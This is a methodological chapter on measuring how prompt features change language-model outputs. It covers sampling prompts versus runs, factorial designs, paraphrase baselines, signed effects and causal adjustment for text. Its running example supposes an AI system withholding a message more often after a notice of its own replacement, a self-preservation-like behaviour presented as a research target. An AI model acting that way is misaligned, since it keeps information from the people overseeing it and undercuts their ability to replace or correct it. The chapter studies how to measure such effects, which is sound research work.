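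The last row of the table addresses an objection that could arise after the experiment. Many of the texts mention dates around 1990, which might remind readers of a time when America was more powerful, and texts with such dates were more likely to contain the commitment. But some texts with the commitment had no such dates and some without it had them, so Fong and Grimmer could code the dates and adjust for them, and the estimates hardly changed. In a study with one text per condition, the dates might have appeared only alongside the commitment, and answering the objection would have taken a new experiment.

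### More prompts or more runs

With a language model, it is tempting to write a few prompts and run each of them many times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula that shows what this costs. If a researcher runs $n$ prompts $K$ times each, the standard error of the average is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}/K}{n}},$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the true rates across prompts and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance across runs of the same prompt. More runs shrink only the second term, while more prompts shrink both.

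Suppose the system withholds the message in 20% of runs on average, and the rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2. A yes-or-no outcome with a 20% rate has a variance of $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. Differences between prompts account for $0.2^2 = 0.04$ of it, which leaves 0.12 within prompts. The table shows four ways to allocate 1,000 responses.

| Prompts | Runs of each | Standard error |
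|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 6.4 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.3 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 points |

With ten prompts, the standard error cannot fall below 6.3 points, however many times the researcher runs each one. Running 500 prompts twice is almost as precise as running 1,000 prompts once, and the repeated runs also let the researcher estimate how much of the variation is between prompts.

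Treating the 1,000 responses from ten prompts as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 points, about five times too small. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses a correction from survey sampling called the design effect, $1 + \rho(K-1)$, where $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between prompts, here $0.04/0.16 = 0.25$. With $K = 100$ runs per prompt, the design effect is 25.75, so the 1,000 responses contain as much information as 39 independent ones.

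Ten prompts are also too few to estimate the standard error reliably. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups, below which the usual correction for grouping tends to underestimate the standard error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual confidence intervals fail in small samples, even with that correction.

Running every prompt both with and without the feature improves precision, because a prompt with a high rate of withholding then raises the average of both conditions. Miller recommends such paired comparisons for two models that answer the same questions, and the same arithmetic applies to two versions of a prompt. If the effect of the notice varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about 13 points, ten prompts with 100 runs of each version give a standard error of 4.3 points, compared with 9.1 if each condition used ten different prompts.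 With 500 prompts and two runs of each version, pairing reduces the standard error from 2.0 to 1.6 points.

The researcher can also work out beforehand how many prompts she needs. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\omega^2 + 2V_{\text{within}}/K}{\delta^2},$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the effect between prompts. With the numbers above, a 4-point effect takes about 670 prompts with two runs of each version, or about 200 prompts with ten runs. The first option uses about 2,700 responses and the second about 4,000, so the choice depends on whether writing prompts or running them costs more.

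Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, because this changes the behaviour under study. Suppose a single word determines whether the model withholds the message, and the notice raises the probability of withholding from 20% to 40%. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the more likely word, so it passes the message on with or without the notice, and the effect disappears.

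### Varying several features at once

In a factorial design, the researcher varies two or more features independently and includes every combination. This shows whether the effect of one feature depends on another.

Awuni and colleagues varied two features of a user's message naming a wrong answer, to separate their effects. The user either suggested the answer as a candidate or asserted that it was correct, and either did or didn't ask the model to verify the question independently. The questions were in six African languages, while the user's messages were in English. The table shows how often seven models chose the wrong answer after first answering correctly.

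| | No request to verify | Request to verify | Effect of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answer | 54.1% | 26.8% | −27 points |
| Asserted answer | 74.7% | 67.0% | −8 points |
| Effect of asserting | +21 points | +40 points | |

Asserting the wrong answer raised the rate by 30.4 points on average, but the increase was twice as large when the prompt included the request to verify as when it didn't. Asserting the answer also multiplied the odds by more with the request (about 5.5) than without it (about 2.5). In a simpler study, researchers might have compared "the answer is B" with "someone suggested B, please verify", which differ in both features, and would have attributed the whole difference to the assertion.

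The 30.4 points are an average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines this as the average change in the outcome when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, averaged over the distribution of the others. The researcher chooses that distribution. If 90% of the messages had included the request to verify, instead of half, the average effect of asserting would have been about 38 points.

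The experiment also shows how much uncertainty comes from using only a few wordings. Each of the four conditions had three wordings, and the effect of asserting was 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 points across them. The 95% interval for the average effect ran from 28.4 to 32.3 points when Awuni and colleagues treated the wordings as fixed, and from 20.7 to 42.0 when they also resampled the wordings. Even the wider interval is a rough guide, as they acknowledge, because three wordings are a small sample of those a user might choose.

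The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so researchers sometimes save money by running only some of them. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) compared five changes to a language model's design by training 16 of the 32 possible combinations. Such a fractional design makes some effects impossible to tell apart. In the running example, suppose the researcher varies the notice, an urgent tone and a goal, but uses only four of the eight combinations.

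| Notice | Urgent tone | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no |
| no | no | yes |

The urgent tone and the goal each appear in half of the prompts with the notice and half of those without it, so neither alone can confound the effect of the notice. But the prompts with the notice have both or neither, while the prompts without it have exactly one. If urgency and a goal together make the system withhold more than the sum of their separate effects, the extra withholding will look like an effect of the notice.

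Running a prompt costs far less than training a model, so prompt studies can usually test every combination of a few features. The researcher can set the features of each prompt by flipping a separate coin for each one. With three features and 1,000 prompts, each of the eight combinations will turn up about 125 times, and the estimate for every feature uses all 1,000 prompts. Järviniemi and colleagues study twelve factors of misbehaviour together. But independent coin flips can produce odd prompts, such as a relaxed message about a fire in the server room. Leaving out these combinations makes the prompts more natural, but the features are then no longer independent.

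### Comparing an edit with a harmless one

A model might change its answer after any edit, so a changed answer doesn't by itself show that the edited feature mattered. Yang and colleagues tested this with 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender has no bearing on the diagnosis. When they swapped the gender, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9% of its answers. When they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%, a difference well within chance ($p = 0.27$). A larger version with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase ($p = 0.04$), so gender seemed to have a small effect in that model.

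The comparison is fair only if the two edits are about equally large. On one medical question, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when the paraphrase altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore measure the share of tokens that the edit of interest changes, then have another language model write a paraphrase that changes the same share, to within half a percentage point. The paraphrasing model gets up to 50 attempts per text. In one patient's description, swapping the gender changed one token, and the matching paraphrase changed "a somewhat intense ache" to "a fairly intense ache".

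They then compare the two edits prompt by prompt. For prompt $i$, let $p_i$ be the original, $p_i'$ the version with the edit of interest and $p_i''$ the paraphrase. If $d$ measures how far apart a model's outputs are for two prompts, the quantity to test is

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'').$$

A one-sided $t$-test checks whether the average of $\Delta_i$ is above zero, that is, whether the edit of interest changes the output more than the paraphrase does on average. The test compares the two edits within each prompt, so prompts where the model is uncertain and any edit changes its output don't favour either one.

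For $d$, the researchers prefer measures based on the probabilities that the model gives to each answer. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ with their midpoint $M$:

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac12\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac12\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}.$$

The divergence between the model's answer probabilities before and after an edit is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. The divergence is about 0.02, but the change doesn't count as a flip because "yes" is still the most likely answer. A drop from 52% to 48% does count as a flip, although the divergence is only about 0.001. In simulations with effects of known size, the divergence detected moderate effects almost every time, while flip rates detected them barely more often than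 the 5% expected from false alarms.

These measures need access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial providers don't offer, and they don't suit long responses. For the withheld messages, the researcher would have to estimate each probability by running the prompt many times. Flip rates from single runs would be nearly useless here, because with the within-prompt variance of 0.12 from the earlier calculation, two runs of the same prompt disagree 24% of the time.

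Yang and colleagues applied the method to MedPerturb, a study of 100 patient descriptions which had reported that changes of gender and style influence models more than they influence doctors. They ran 120 tests, covering four edits, three medical questions, five measures and two Llama models. Only five were significant after a correction for multiple testing, and all five concerned expressive language, such as exclamation marks and "really", in the smaller model. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling of the same prompt did, but 12 of those 14 effects could not be distinguished from the effects of paraphrasing.

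The method can detect a strong effect. After a gender swap, the small Llama model changed its answer to "Is this patient male?" in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. But with only 100 patients, the method could miss small effects, so the 115 other results don't show that gender and style have no influence. Paraphrases of the most heavily edited texts were also often smaller changes than intended, which made it somewhat too easy to get the five positive results.

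### Flips that cancel out

The figures of 14.9% and 14.1% suggest that swapping the gender flips the small model's answers about as often as paraphrasing does. The two edits could still have different effects, because a flip rate doesn't measure which way the answers change. In an invented case, 200 of 1,000 prompts lead to a withheld message before any edit.

| Edit | Passed on → withheld | Withheld → passed on | Flip rate | Change in withholding |
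|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the notice | 130 | 20 | 15% | +11 points |
| Paraphrase | 75 | 75 | 15% | 0 points |

Both edits flip 150 outcomes, but the notice raises the number of withheld messages from 200 to 310, while the paraphrase leaves it unchanged. A researcher who compared only the flip rates would dismiss the notice's effect.

Young and Matthews (2026) found this pattern in real data. In *EQUITRIAGE*, they asked models to judge how urgently emergency patients needed care, then changed the patient's gender or name. For DeepSeek-V3.1, changing only the gender flipped 11.0% of the judgements, and replacing the name with another of the same gender flipped 9.9%. But after the gender change, the model judged the woman's case less urgent in about 6.7% of pairs and the man's in about 4.3%, a ratio of 1.57. After the name change, the corresponding ratio was 1.02, so the flips nearly cancelled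 out. Nemotron-3-Super changed its judgement in 43.8% of pairs when both name and gender changed, but the flips were almost balanced, with a ratio of 0.92.

Yang and colleagues deal with direction in a regression. They gave Qwen models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. The outcome $y$ is the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse". For each biography, they computed the difference between the gender-swapped version and a paraphrase, and fitted

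$$y_{\text{swapped},i} - y_{\text{paraphrased},i} = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $d_i$ is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male. If a model associates women with nursing, the difference should be negative for swaps to female and positive for swaps to male, and both kinds of swap push $\beta$ below zero. Random changes in either direction average out.

The signs also remove any shift caused by editing itself. With equal numbers of swaps in each direction, the estimate is half the gap between the two average differences. Suppose every swap lowers the log-odds by 0.3, whatever its direction, and being female lowers them by another 0.5. The average difference is then −0.8 for swaps to female and +0.2 for swaps to male, and half the gap is −0.5, the effect of gender alone.

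The estimate was about −0.5 for both Qwen models, so changing a person's gender to female cut the odds of "professor" by around 40%. Yet in the larger model the gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase, because the model was usually too sure of its answer for a shift of this size to change it. The same design would work for the replacement notice. The researcher could add the notice to half of the prompts and remove it from the other half, which originally contained it.

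Yang and colleagues also reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of scenarios in which a model makes a yes-or-no decision about a person. In the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 demographic comparisons was significantly different from a paraphrase, but these tests again measured the size of the changes without their direction. If paraphrases raise the log-odds in some scenarios and lower them in others, their average effect could be close to zero, well below the average effect of race. The researchers did not use the regression because each comparison had a fixed reference profile, but they could have checked this by averaging the signed changes.

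Unsigned measures remain useful when an effect has no single direction. A gender swap could change one patient's diagnosis from a heart attack to anxiety and another's from anxiety to a heart attack. These changes might cancel out in a signed average, but an unsigned measure would count both.

### Choosing the harmless edit

A paraphrase is a natural comparison for a small edit, but it can have an effect of its own. Yang and colleagues point out that rewording a medical description can shift its emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. The edit being tested then needs a larger effect to stand out. Paraphrases can also push a model in a consistent direction. When the researchers repeated a study of pain treatment with the older model GPT-2 Large, paraphrasing changed the average probability of denying treatment in all 28 comparisons.

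The conclusion can also depend on which kind of harmless edit is used for comparison. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed multiple-choice questions in several ways that left the right answer the same. Claude Opus 4.5 lost up to 6.5 percentage points of accuracy from typos and other changes to individual words, averaged over six benchmarks, but only 0.4 points from paraphrases. They suggest that paraphrases by a language model may make questions easier because they standardise the language. Whether a 3-point drop from another edit looks large therefore depends on whether it is compared with the drop from paraphrases or from typos.

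A paraphrase is a poor comparison for an added notice because it adds no information. The sentence about payroll software is a better one, since it shows how the system reacts to an unrelated announcement. Yang and colleagues also tried adding an irrelevant sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment." Uncertain and expressive language seemed to have much larger effects when compared with that sentence than when compared with paraphrases, but the uncertain and expressive edits also changed far more of the text.

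An effect can be real even if harmless edits change individual outputs more. In the Hong Kong experiment, Fong and Grimmer varied verb tense at random and averaged over it, so they didn't need to show that the commitment moved readers more than a change of tense did. A study that measures signed changes across many independently varied wordings can estimate the average effect without a paraphrase baseline. The baseline is essential when the evidence is flip rates, or when the claim is that a model is especially sensitive to one feature.

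### The decisions in order

For the replacement notice, a researcher could make the design decisions in this order.

1. Choose the population of prompts and decide whether the claim concerns notices as companies usually write them or only the prospect of replacement.
2. Write an unrelated announcement of about the same length for the prompts without the notice, unless the question is what happens when a company sends no announcement at all.
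3. Write many versions of both announcements, and vary the details that a critic might blame, such as dates, tone and the reason given.
4. List other features that might change the effect, such as a goal or an urgent tone, and flip a separate coin for each of them in every prompt.
5. Run a small pilot with at least two runs per prompt to estimate the variance between and within prompts, then calculate how many new prompts the main study needs.
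6. Run every prompt with both announcements, at the temperature the company actually uses.
7. Make the signed change in the rate of withholding the main outcome. If flip rates are also of interest, include a harmless edit of the same size and repeated runs of unedited prompts.
8. Fix the judge's instructions and the statistical test before the main runs, and calculate the standard error from the differences between prompts, not from the total number of responses.

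## Adjusting for the rest of the text

A researcher can't always write her own prompts. The company may have only last year's logs, in which managers wrote whatever they liked. Or it may have asked a language model to add the replacement notice to existing prompts, and the rewritten prompts are also longer and more formal. In both cases, the prompts with the notice differ from the others in other ways too, and the researcher has to correct for these other differences statistically.

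### Too little information, or too much

A common tool for this is the propensity score, $e(C) = \Pr(Z=1 \mid C)$, the probability that a text has the feature ($Z=1$) given a description $C$ of the rest of the text. Each prompt that has the notice gets a weight of $1/e(C)$, and each prompt without it gets $1/(1-e(C))$, so prompts that are unusual for their group count for more.

Suppose that the company has 400 logged prompts, half of them with the notice, and that tone and withholding are related as in the earlier example about urgency.

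| Prompt | Number | Withheld | Score given the tone | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, no notice | 150 | 2% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 200 |
| Calm, notice | 50 | 6% | 0.25 | 4 | 200 |
| Urgent, no notice | 50 | 10% | 0.75 | 4 | 200 |
| Urgent, notice | 150 | 14% | 0.75 | 1.33 | 200 |

Without weights, the rates are again 12% and 4%, a difference of 8 points. Weighting changes them to 10% and 6%, which gives the correct difference of 4 points.

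This works because the analyst knew that tone mattered. If she doesn't know what matters, she might describe each prompt with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. A crude embedding might not capture the tone, in which case every score is 0.5, every weight is 2, and the estimate is again 8 points. A rich embedding captures both the tone and the notice, so the score is 1 for every prompt with the notice and 0 for every other prompt. All the weights are then 1, and the estimate is still 8 points. Estimated scores are often close to 0 or 1 without reaching them, which can be worse. A prompt without the notice but with a score of 0.99 gets a weight of 100, so a few unusual prompts can determine the estimate.

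*The Confounder Trap*, published in July 2026, gives a formula for how quickly overlap disappears. Let $R$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when guessing the feature from the description. Then for any $\alpha$ below one half,

$$\Pr\big(\alpha \le e(C) \le 1-\alpha\big) \le \frac{R}{\alpha}.$$

If a prompt's score is between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, even the best guess about whether it contains the notice is wrong with a probability of at least $\alpha$. So if a classifier misjudges only 1% of new prompts, at most 10% of prompts can have scores between 0.1 and 0.9. In the table, someone who knows only the tone guesses wrong 25% of the time, so a much lower error would mean that the description contains the notice itself. With real logs, nobody knows how well the true confounders predict the notice, so nobody knows what level of accuracy would show that the description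 contains it.

### Coding the suspects

The simplest remedy is to list the features that might be confounders, write a codebook function for each, and adjust for those alone. With two or three yes-or-no features, the researcher can compare prompts with and without the notice within each combination, then average the differences. She has to assume that the list contains nothing the notice itself causes and that it contains every confounder, though she may have forgotten one. Each combination also has to occur both with and without the notice. The list doesn't include the notice, so this overlap fails only if a listed feature nearly coincides with it.

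Adjusting for even a crude description of the text can work well. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, had survey participants write arguments about climate change, gun control and immigration. Other participants edited the arguments to make them more or less humble, where humility meant willingness to admit that the writer could be wrong. The experiment produced 6,994 ratings of 1,830 texts and a trustworthy estimate of the effect of humility. The researchers then made respectfulness a confounder by keeping or dropping texts based on their respectfulness and raising the ratings of the respectful ones. Adjusting for topic alone produced wrong estimates. Weighting by plain word counts produced estimates close to the truth, while two methods built on language models failed.

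Tierney and colleagues attribute the language model's failure mainly to a lack of overlap, and in every simulated dataset the model gave at least one text a score of exactly 0 or 1. But this seems to be only part of the explanation. Depending on the outcome, between 67% and 85% of the language model's scores lay between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 83% of the scores from word counts. The two methods therefore had about as much overlap as each other on two of the six outcomes, even though only the word counts succeeded. The researchers also suggest that the language model didn't capture the confounder.

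### Double machine learning

A list of fifty features, or a count of every word, produces too many combinations to compare one by one. The analyst has to fit models instead, and a flexible model can be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. Double machine learning, which Chernozhukov and colleagues introduced in 2018, limits the damage by using two models. One predicts the response from the description, separately for texts with the feature, $\mu_1(C)$, and without it, $\mu_0(C)$. The other predicts the propensity score. The estimate is the average over all texts of

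$$\mu_1(C_i) - \mu_0(C_i) + \frac{Z_i\,(Y_i - \mu_1(C_i))}{e(C_i)} - \frac{(1-Z_i)(Y_i - \mu_0(C_i))}{1-e(C_i)}.$$

The first two terms are the predicted effect, and the other two correct it using the weighted prediction errors. Suppose the response model for the 400 prompts ignores tone and predicts 12% with the notice and 4% without it, so the predicted effect is 8 points. The weighted rates are 10% and 6%, so the first prediction is 2 points too high and the second 2 points too low. The corrected effect is $8 - 2 - 2 = 4$ points. If the response model is right and the scores are wrong, the prediction errors average zero for each tone and the result is again 4.

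When both models are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends roughly on the product of their errors, which is much smaller than either error. The analyst also uses cross-fitting, a form of sample splitting. She divides the texts into, say, five parts, fits the models on four, applies them to the fifth, and repeats this so that each part is held out once. Without cross-fitting, a flexible model would fit the noise in the same responses it is meant to correct.

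None of this restores overlap. If the description reveals the notice, the formula divides by numbers close to zero.

### Using the whole text

Pryzant and colleagues took the most direct approach in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2021). They used BERT, an early language model, to predict the response from the full text with and without the feature. For example, they wanted to know whether polite complaints get faster answers. Fong and Grimmer objected to this proposal on the grounds that a given text either has the feature or lacks it. Lin Gui and Victor Veitch later added a propensity score calculated from the predicted responses instead of the text.

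The objection matters in practice. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) applied both methods to 5,291 ratings from Fong and Grimmer's experiment with candidate biographies, to estimate how mentioning a military background changes the rating out of 100. Pryzant and colleagues' method gave −4.3 points, with a 95% interval only 0.07 points wide, while Gui and Veitch's gave +45.7. All 5,291 propensity scores were below 0.01 or above 0.99.

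### Masking the words that define the feature

If particular words reveal the feature, the analyst can remove them before a machine describes the text. For the replacement notice, she might delete "replace", "retire" and "successor", then compute the description from what remains. *The Confounder Trap* proves that this preserves overlap, assuming the remaining text carries no information about the feature beyond what the confounders carry. In that case, if scores based on the confounders alone all fall between 0.25 and 0.75, the scores after masking do too.

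The researchers first tested this on simulated documents in which the feature's true effect was 0.5 and some topics both influenced the outcome and occurred more often alongside the feature. They fitted a topic model, found the two topics that corresponded to having and lacking the feature, deleted the top words of both and fitted the model again.

| Method | Average bias | Documents with scores outside 0.1 to 0.9 |
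|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.110 | |
| Weighting, full text | 0.090 | 99.98% |
| Weighting, masked text | 0.009 | 1.7% |
| Regression, full text | 0.019 | |
| Regression, masked text | 0.009 | |

Weighting with the full text barely helped because the researchers had capped the scores at 0.1 and 0.9, which gave almost every document the same weight. Regression with the full text did much better despite the missing overlap. The simulated outcome was a linear function of the topics, as the regression assumed, so the regression could extrapolate correctly to documents that didn't exist. An analyst of real logs can't count on such extrapolation being correct.

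For language models, the researchers replace each defining word with a blank marker instead of deleting it, which preserves the word order. The blanks can also reveal the feature, for instance if every prompt with a notice has one blank and no other prompt has any. The researchers therefore train the model on the masked text but apply it to the original text. The original text has no blanks, and the model has never learned to connect the defining words with the feature. During training, they also penalise scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. The proof doesn't cover this version.

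One test of masking used about 13,500 Amazon reviews with simulated purchases, where the feature was positive rather than negative wording. Masking cut the bias in the purchase rate from 15 points to 3 when confounding was weak, and from 23 points to 10 when it was strong. The methods of Pryzant and of Gui and Veitch left biases of 15 to 24 points. However, the test favoured masking because the simulated confounders were derived from the masked text, so the removed words could not contain any confounding. In real prompts they often do, as when "Scrap the assistant now" both announces a replacement and sounds urgent.

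In the method's one real application, the true effect was unknown. Among 8,000 complaints to the US consumer finance agency, hedged complaints got a timely response 3.3 percentage points less often than confident ones. After masking and adjustment, the difference was −0.6 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +2.3. The researchers conclude that hedging has no effect, but the interval also includes the unadjusted difference of −3.3 points.

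Masking works well for features defined by a word list. The replacement notice is a borderline case, because a manager can write "Friday will be your last day with us" without using any word on the list.

### Steered texts and residualised embeddings

Feldman and colleagues deal with texts that a model has rewritten imperfectly. They generate texts by steering, which means changing a model's internal activations while it writes. They pick a unit of a sparse autoencoder that represents a concept, such as insults, and add its direction $w$ to the activations $a$ at every step:

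$$a' = a + \alpha\,\lVert a \rVert\, w.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength, and multiplying by the length of $a$ keeps the push in proportion to the model's current state. They then measure how strongly the concept is present in the finished text by averaging the similarity between the activations and $w$ over all its tokens. Texts that score in the top fifth count as having the feature, and those in the bottom fifth count as lacking it. They generate 607,500 texts in total, using 25 strengths, three models, three datasets and several concepts.

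Steering is rarely "surgical", as Feldman and colleagues put it. In one example, Qwen 2.5 plays a city council member replying to a resident who wants to ban leaf blowers. Without steering, the council member thanks the resident and supports the ban. With the insult direction at a strength of 0.2, the council member is still polite, and the measured presence of insults has hardly changed, but he or she now doubts the ban. At 0.5, the council member sneers at the resident's "failed attempts at relevance". A reader rating the first and last replies would react to the change of opinion as well as to the insult. One set of replies could differ by chance, but related concepts probably do change together in a model's activations. Feldman and colleagues therefore prefer concepts whose presence rises steadily with the strength $\alpha$ while the text stays coherent, and they found these most often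 in the middle layers.

To adjust for the remaining differences, they compute an embedding of each text and remove information about the feature from it. They predict each number $x_j$ in the embedding from the feature and keep the residual, $\tilde{x}_j = x_j - \hat{x}_j$. Alternatively, they drop the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most, because successful steering concentrates the feature there. They then estimate the effect with a form of double machine learning.

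For any set of controls, the bias is provably at most $2L\delta$, where $\delta$ measures how much the other features still differ between the two groups after adjustment, and $L$ measures how strongly the response can depend on those features. Nobody can observe $\delta$, and the theorem doesn't establish that residualising makes it small.

Removing the feature from the embedding may also remove information needed for the adjustment. Since the feature is either present or absent, predicting a number from it amounts to taking the average of each group. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for urgent prompts and 0 for calm ones. It averages 0.75 among the 200 prompts with the notice and 0.25 among the others. Subtracting these averages leaves both groups with an average of zero, which removes the information that prompts with the notice are more often urgent. A linear regression that controls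 for the resulting number gives an effect of 8 points, the same as with no adjustment. *The Confounder Trap* reports the same failure for LEACE, a related method that removes all linear information about a feature. In its topic-model test, LEACE left a bias of 0.110, the same as in the unadjusted comparison. Feldman and colleagues use more flexible models on embeddings with many dimensions, so their method may not fail so completely, but it could still lose the same information.

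In their simulations, the true effect was 5. Controlling for the full embedding gave an average bias of about 4, residualising reduced it to between 1.2 and 1.6 depending on the model, and dropping the first component reduced it to between 1.0 and 1.2. But they built the simulated outcomes from the residualised embeddings, so whatever the method removed could not have affected the outcome. They also left concepts that responded poorly to steering out of the main results. For those concepts, residualising Qwen's texts gave an average bias of 379.

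### A summary from the model that wrote the text

Imai and Nakamura's method, first circulated in 2024, relies on the fact that an open model's internal state determines the text it writes. That state therefore contains every confounder in the text. It also contains the feature, so the analyst can't control for the state directly. Imai and Nakamura instead extract a smaller summary of the state, which they call a deconfounder.

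1. An open model such as Llama 3 writes the texts, or repeats existing texts word for word. The researcher switches off random sampling, so that the internal state fully determines the text.
2. She saves the internal state $R$ at the last token. For the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. She trains a small neural network that compresses $R$ into a summary $f(R)$ and passes the summary to two predictors of the response, one for texts with the feature and one for texts without it.
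4. On separate data, she estimates the propensity score from $f(R)$ and not from $R$.
5. She puts the predictions and scores into the double machine learning formula, with cross-fitting.

The third step differs from the earlier methods in its training target. Gui and Veitch train their description to predict both the feature and the response, which makes it likely to contain the feature. Imai and Nakamura train their network to predict only the response. The choice between the two predictors already supplies the feature, so including it in the summary as well doesn't improve the prediction.

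The first step can use a different model from the one under study. The company could have Llama 3 repeat its managers' prompts and use Llama's internal states to analyse how the company's own closed system responded.

The key assumption is separability, which means the feature can change without changing the confounders, and the confounders don't determine the feature. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Supplementary Materials*, illustrate this with short sentences. If the feature is a male pronoun and the confounder is the mention of a lawyer or doctor, "He is a lawyer" can become "She is a lawyer" without changing the profession. If the feature is the title "Mr." and the confounder is a male pronoun, separability fails, because changing "Mrs." to "Mr." in "Mrs. Park loves her children" also requires changing "her" to "his".

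They simulated ratings of 4,000 generated biographies, with a true effect of between 10 and 20 points. With moderate confounding and a separable feature, the plain difference in means was off by 8.0 points and the new method by 1.1, and the new method's 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time. When the feature and the confounder were overlapping topics, the new method did worse than the difference in means (off by 6.7 points rather than 4.4), and none of its intervals contained the true effect. Many propensity scores were near zero in that case, and the researchers recommend checking for this as a warning sign. They also score how far the feature restricts the values that the summary can take, from 0 (ideal) to 1.

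On the real ratings of biographies, their method estimated the effect of a military background at +4.9 points (interval 1.9 to 8.6), close to the effects of 3 to 4 points that Fong and Grimmer had found for their two military features. They also reanalysed the Hong Kong experiment, where Fong and Grimmer had randomised seven arguments separately, so an ordinary regression on those arguments should be nearly right.

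| Estimated effect of the commitment | December 2019 | October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the seven arguments | +5.2 | +2.7 |
| Imai and Nakamura | +6.2 | +2.0 |
| Pryzant and colleagues' method | +26.6 | +1.7 |
| Gui and Veitch's method | +24.4 | +2.8 |

The older methods failed badly in the first run and did fine in the second. Since randomisation had already removed most of the confounding, this comparison mainly tests whether a method introduces errors of its own. It is weaker evidence that Imai and Nakamura's method can remove strong confounding from real logs.

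### Adjusting while searching

All of these methods need a feature to start with. In August 2026, Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, proposed a way to search for the most influential feature and adjust for the rest of the text at the same time. The analyst first decides which part of the text must stay fixed, for instance what a prompt asks for, and which part a writer could change, such as its style. A model $m$ predicts the response from the fixed part $S$ and the context $X$. The method then learns a function $f$ that gives every text $A$ a score between a small number $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, and chooses the function that makes

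$$E\big[f(A,X)\,\{Y - m(S,X)\}\big]$$

as large as possible. High scores go to texts whose response exceeds what their content would predict. If the system withholds more than expected after prompts with a certain style, $f$ will pick out that style, which people then have to name.

Because no score reaches 0 or 1, overlap holds by construction. However, the effect is that of shifting towards texts with higher scores, not of switching the feature from absent to present. If all prompts with the same content also have the same score, no shift is possible, and those prompts contribute nothing to the estimate.

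The confounding problem remains in another form. The method assumes that, among texts with the same content and context, the discovered feature is unrelated to their other properties. Wibisono and Wang point out that if formal prompts are also longer, the method estimates the combined effect of formality and length. Style is also hard to separate from content. When they tested two existing style embeddings on short reviews, they could still tell from the embeddings whether a review was about food or drink, with an accuracy of 96% or 97%.

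In a test on online comments with simulated outcomes that depended only on formality, the learned feature scored 1.4 on the paper's measure. A perfect split by formality would score 2.0, and the best split by topic scored 0.24. The paper recommends the method mainly for exploration. Held-out data can show how well the chosen feature performs, but not that it is the most influential.

### Edits by prompt optimisers

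*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, May 2026) runs into most of these difficulties. It analyses 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from DSPy, a prompt optimiser, to find which kinds of edit were associated with higher or lower accuracy. Prompt optimisers are programs that repeatedly rewrite a prompt to raise a model's score on a benchmark.

For each kind of edit, they estimated a propensity score from the state of affairs before the edit, including the old prompt's length, the number of worked examples in it, the benchmark, the model and how much room for improvement was left. They used stabilised weights,

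$$w_i = \frac{Z_i\,\bar{p}}{e(C_i)} + \frac{(1-Z_i)(1-\bar{p})}{1-e(C_i)},$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the overall share of pairs with that kind of edit. Multiplying by these shares keeps the weights close to 1, and the researchers capped them at 10. Weighting moved the estimates by 1.8 percentage points on average. The table gives the adjusted difference in accuracy gain, in percentage points.

| The edit adds | Common sense | Maths | Logic | Multi-hop | Sequential |
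|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant or irrelevant material | +3.2 | −2.1 | −2.3 | −2.7 | −6.0 |
| Prompts to monitor one's reasoning | −1.9 | −2.9 | +1.9 | −1.9 | +6.2 |
| Instructions such as "make sure to" | +1.1 | −10.3 | −2.5 | −4.4 | −0.5 |
| Requests to be brief or simple | −1.1 | 0.0 | −8.3 | +1.2 | +1.1 |

Only the largest effect in each row is still statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. No row contains both a reliable gain and a reliable loss, so the results don't reliably show the apparent changes of sign between types of task. The largest effect overall comes mostly from one benchmark, MultiArith. Before weighting, "make sure to" instructions were associated with a loss of 27.7 points on MultiArith and 1.9 points on GSM8K, another set of maths problems.

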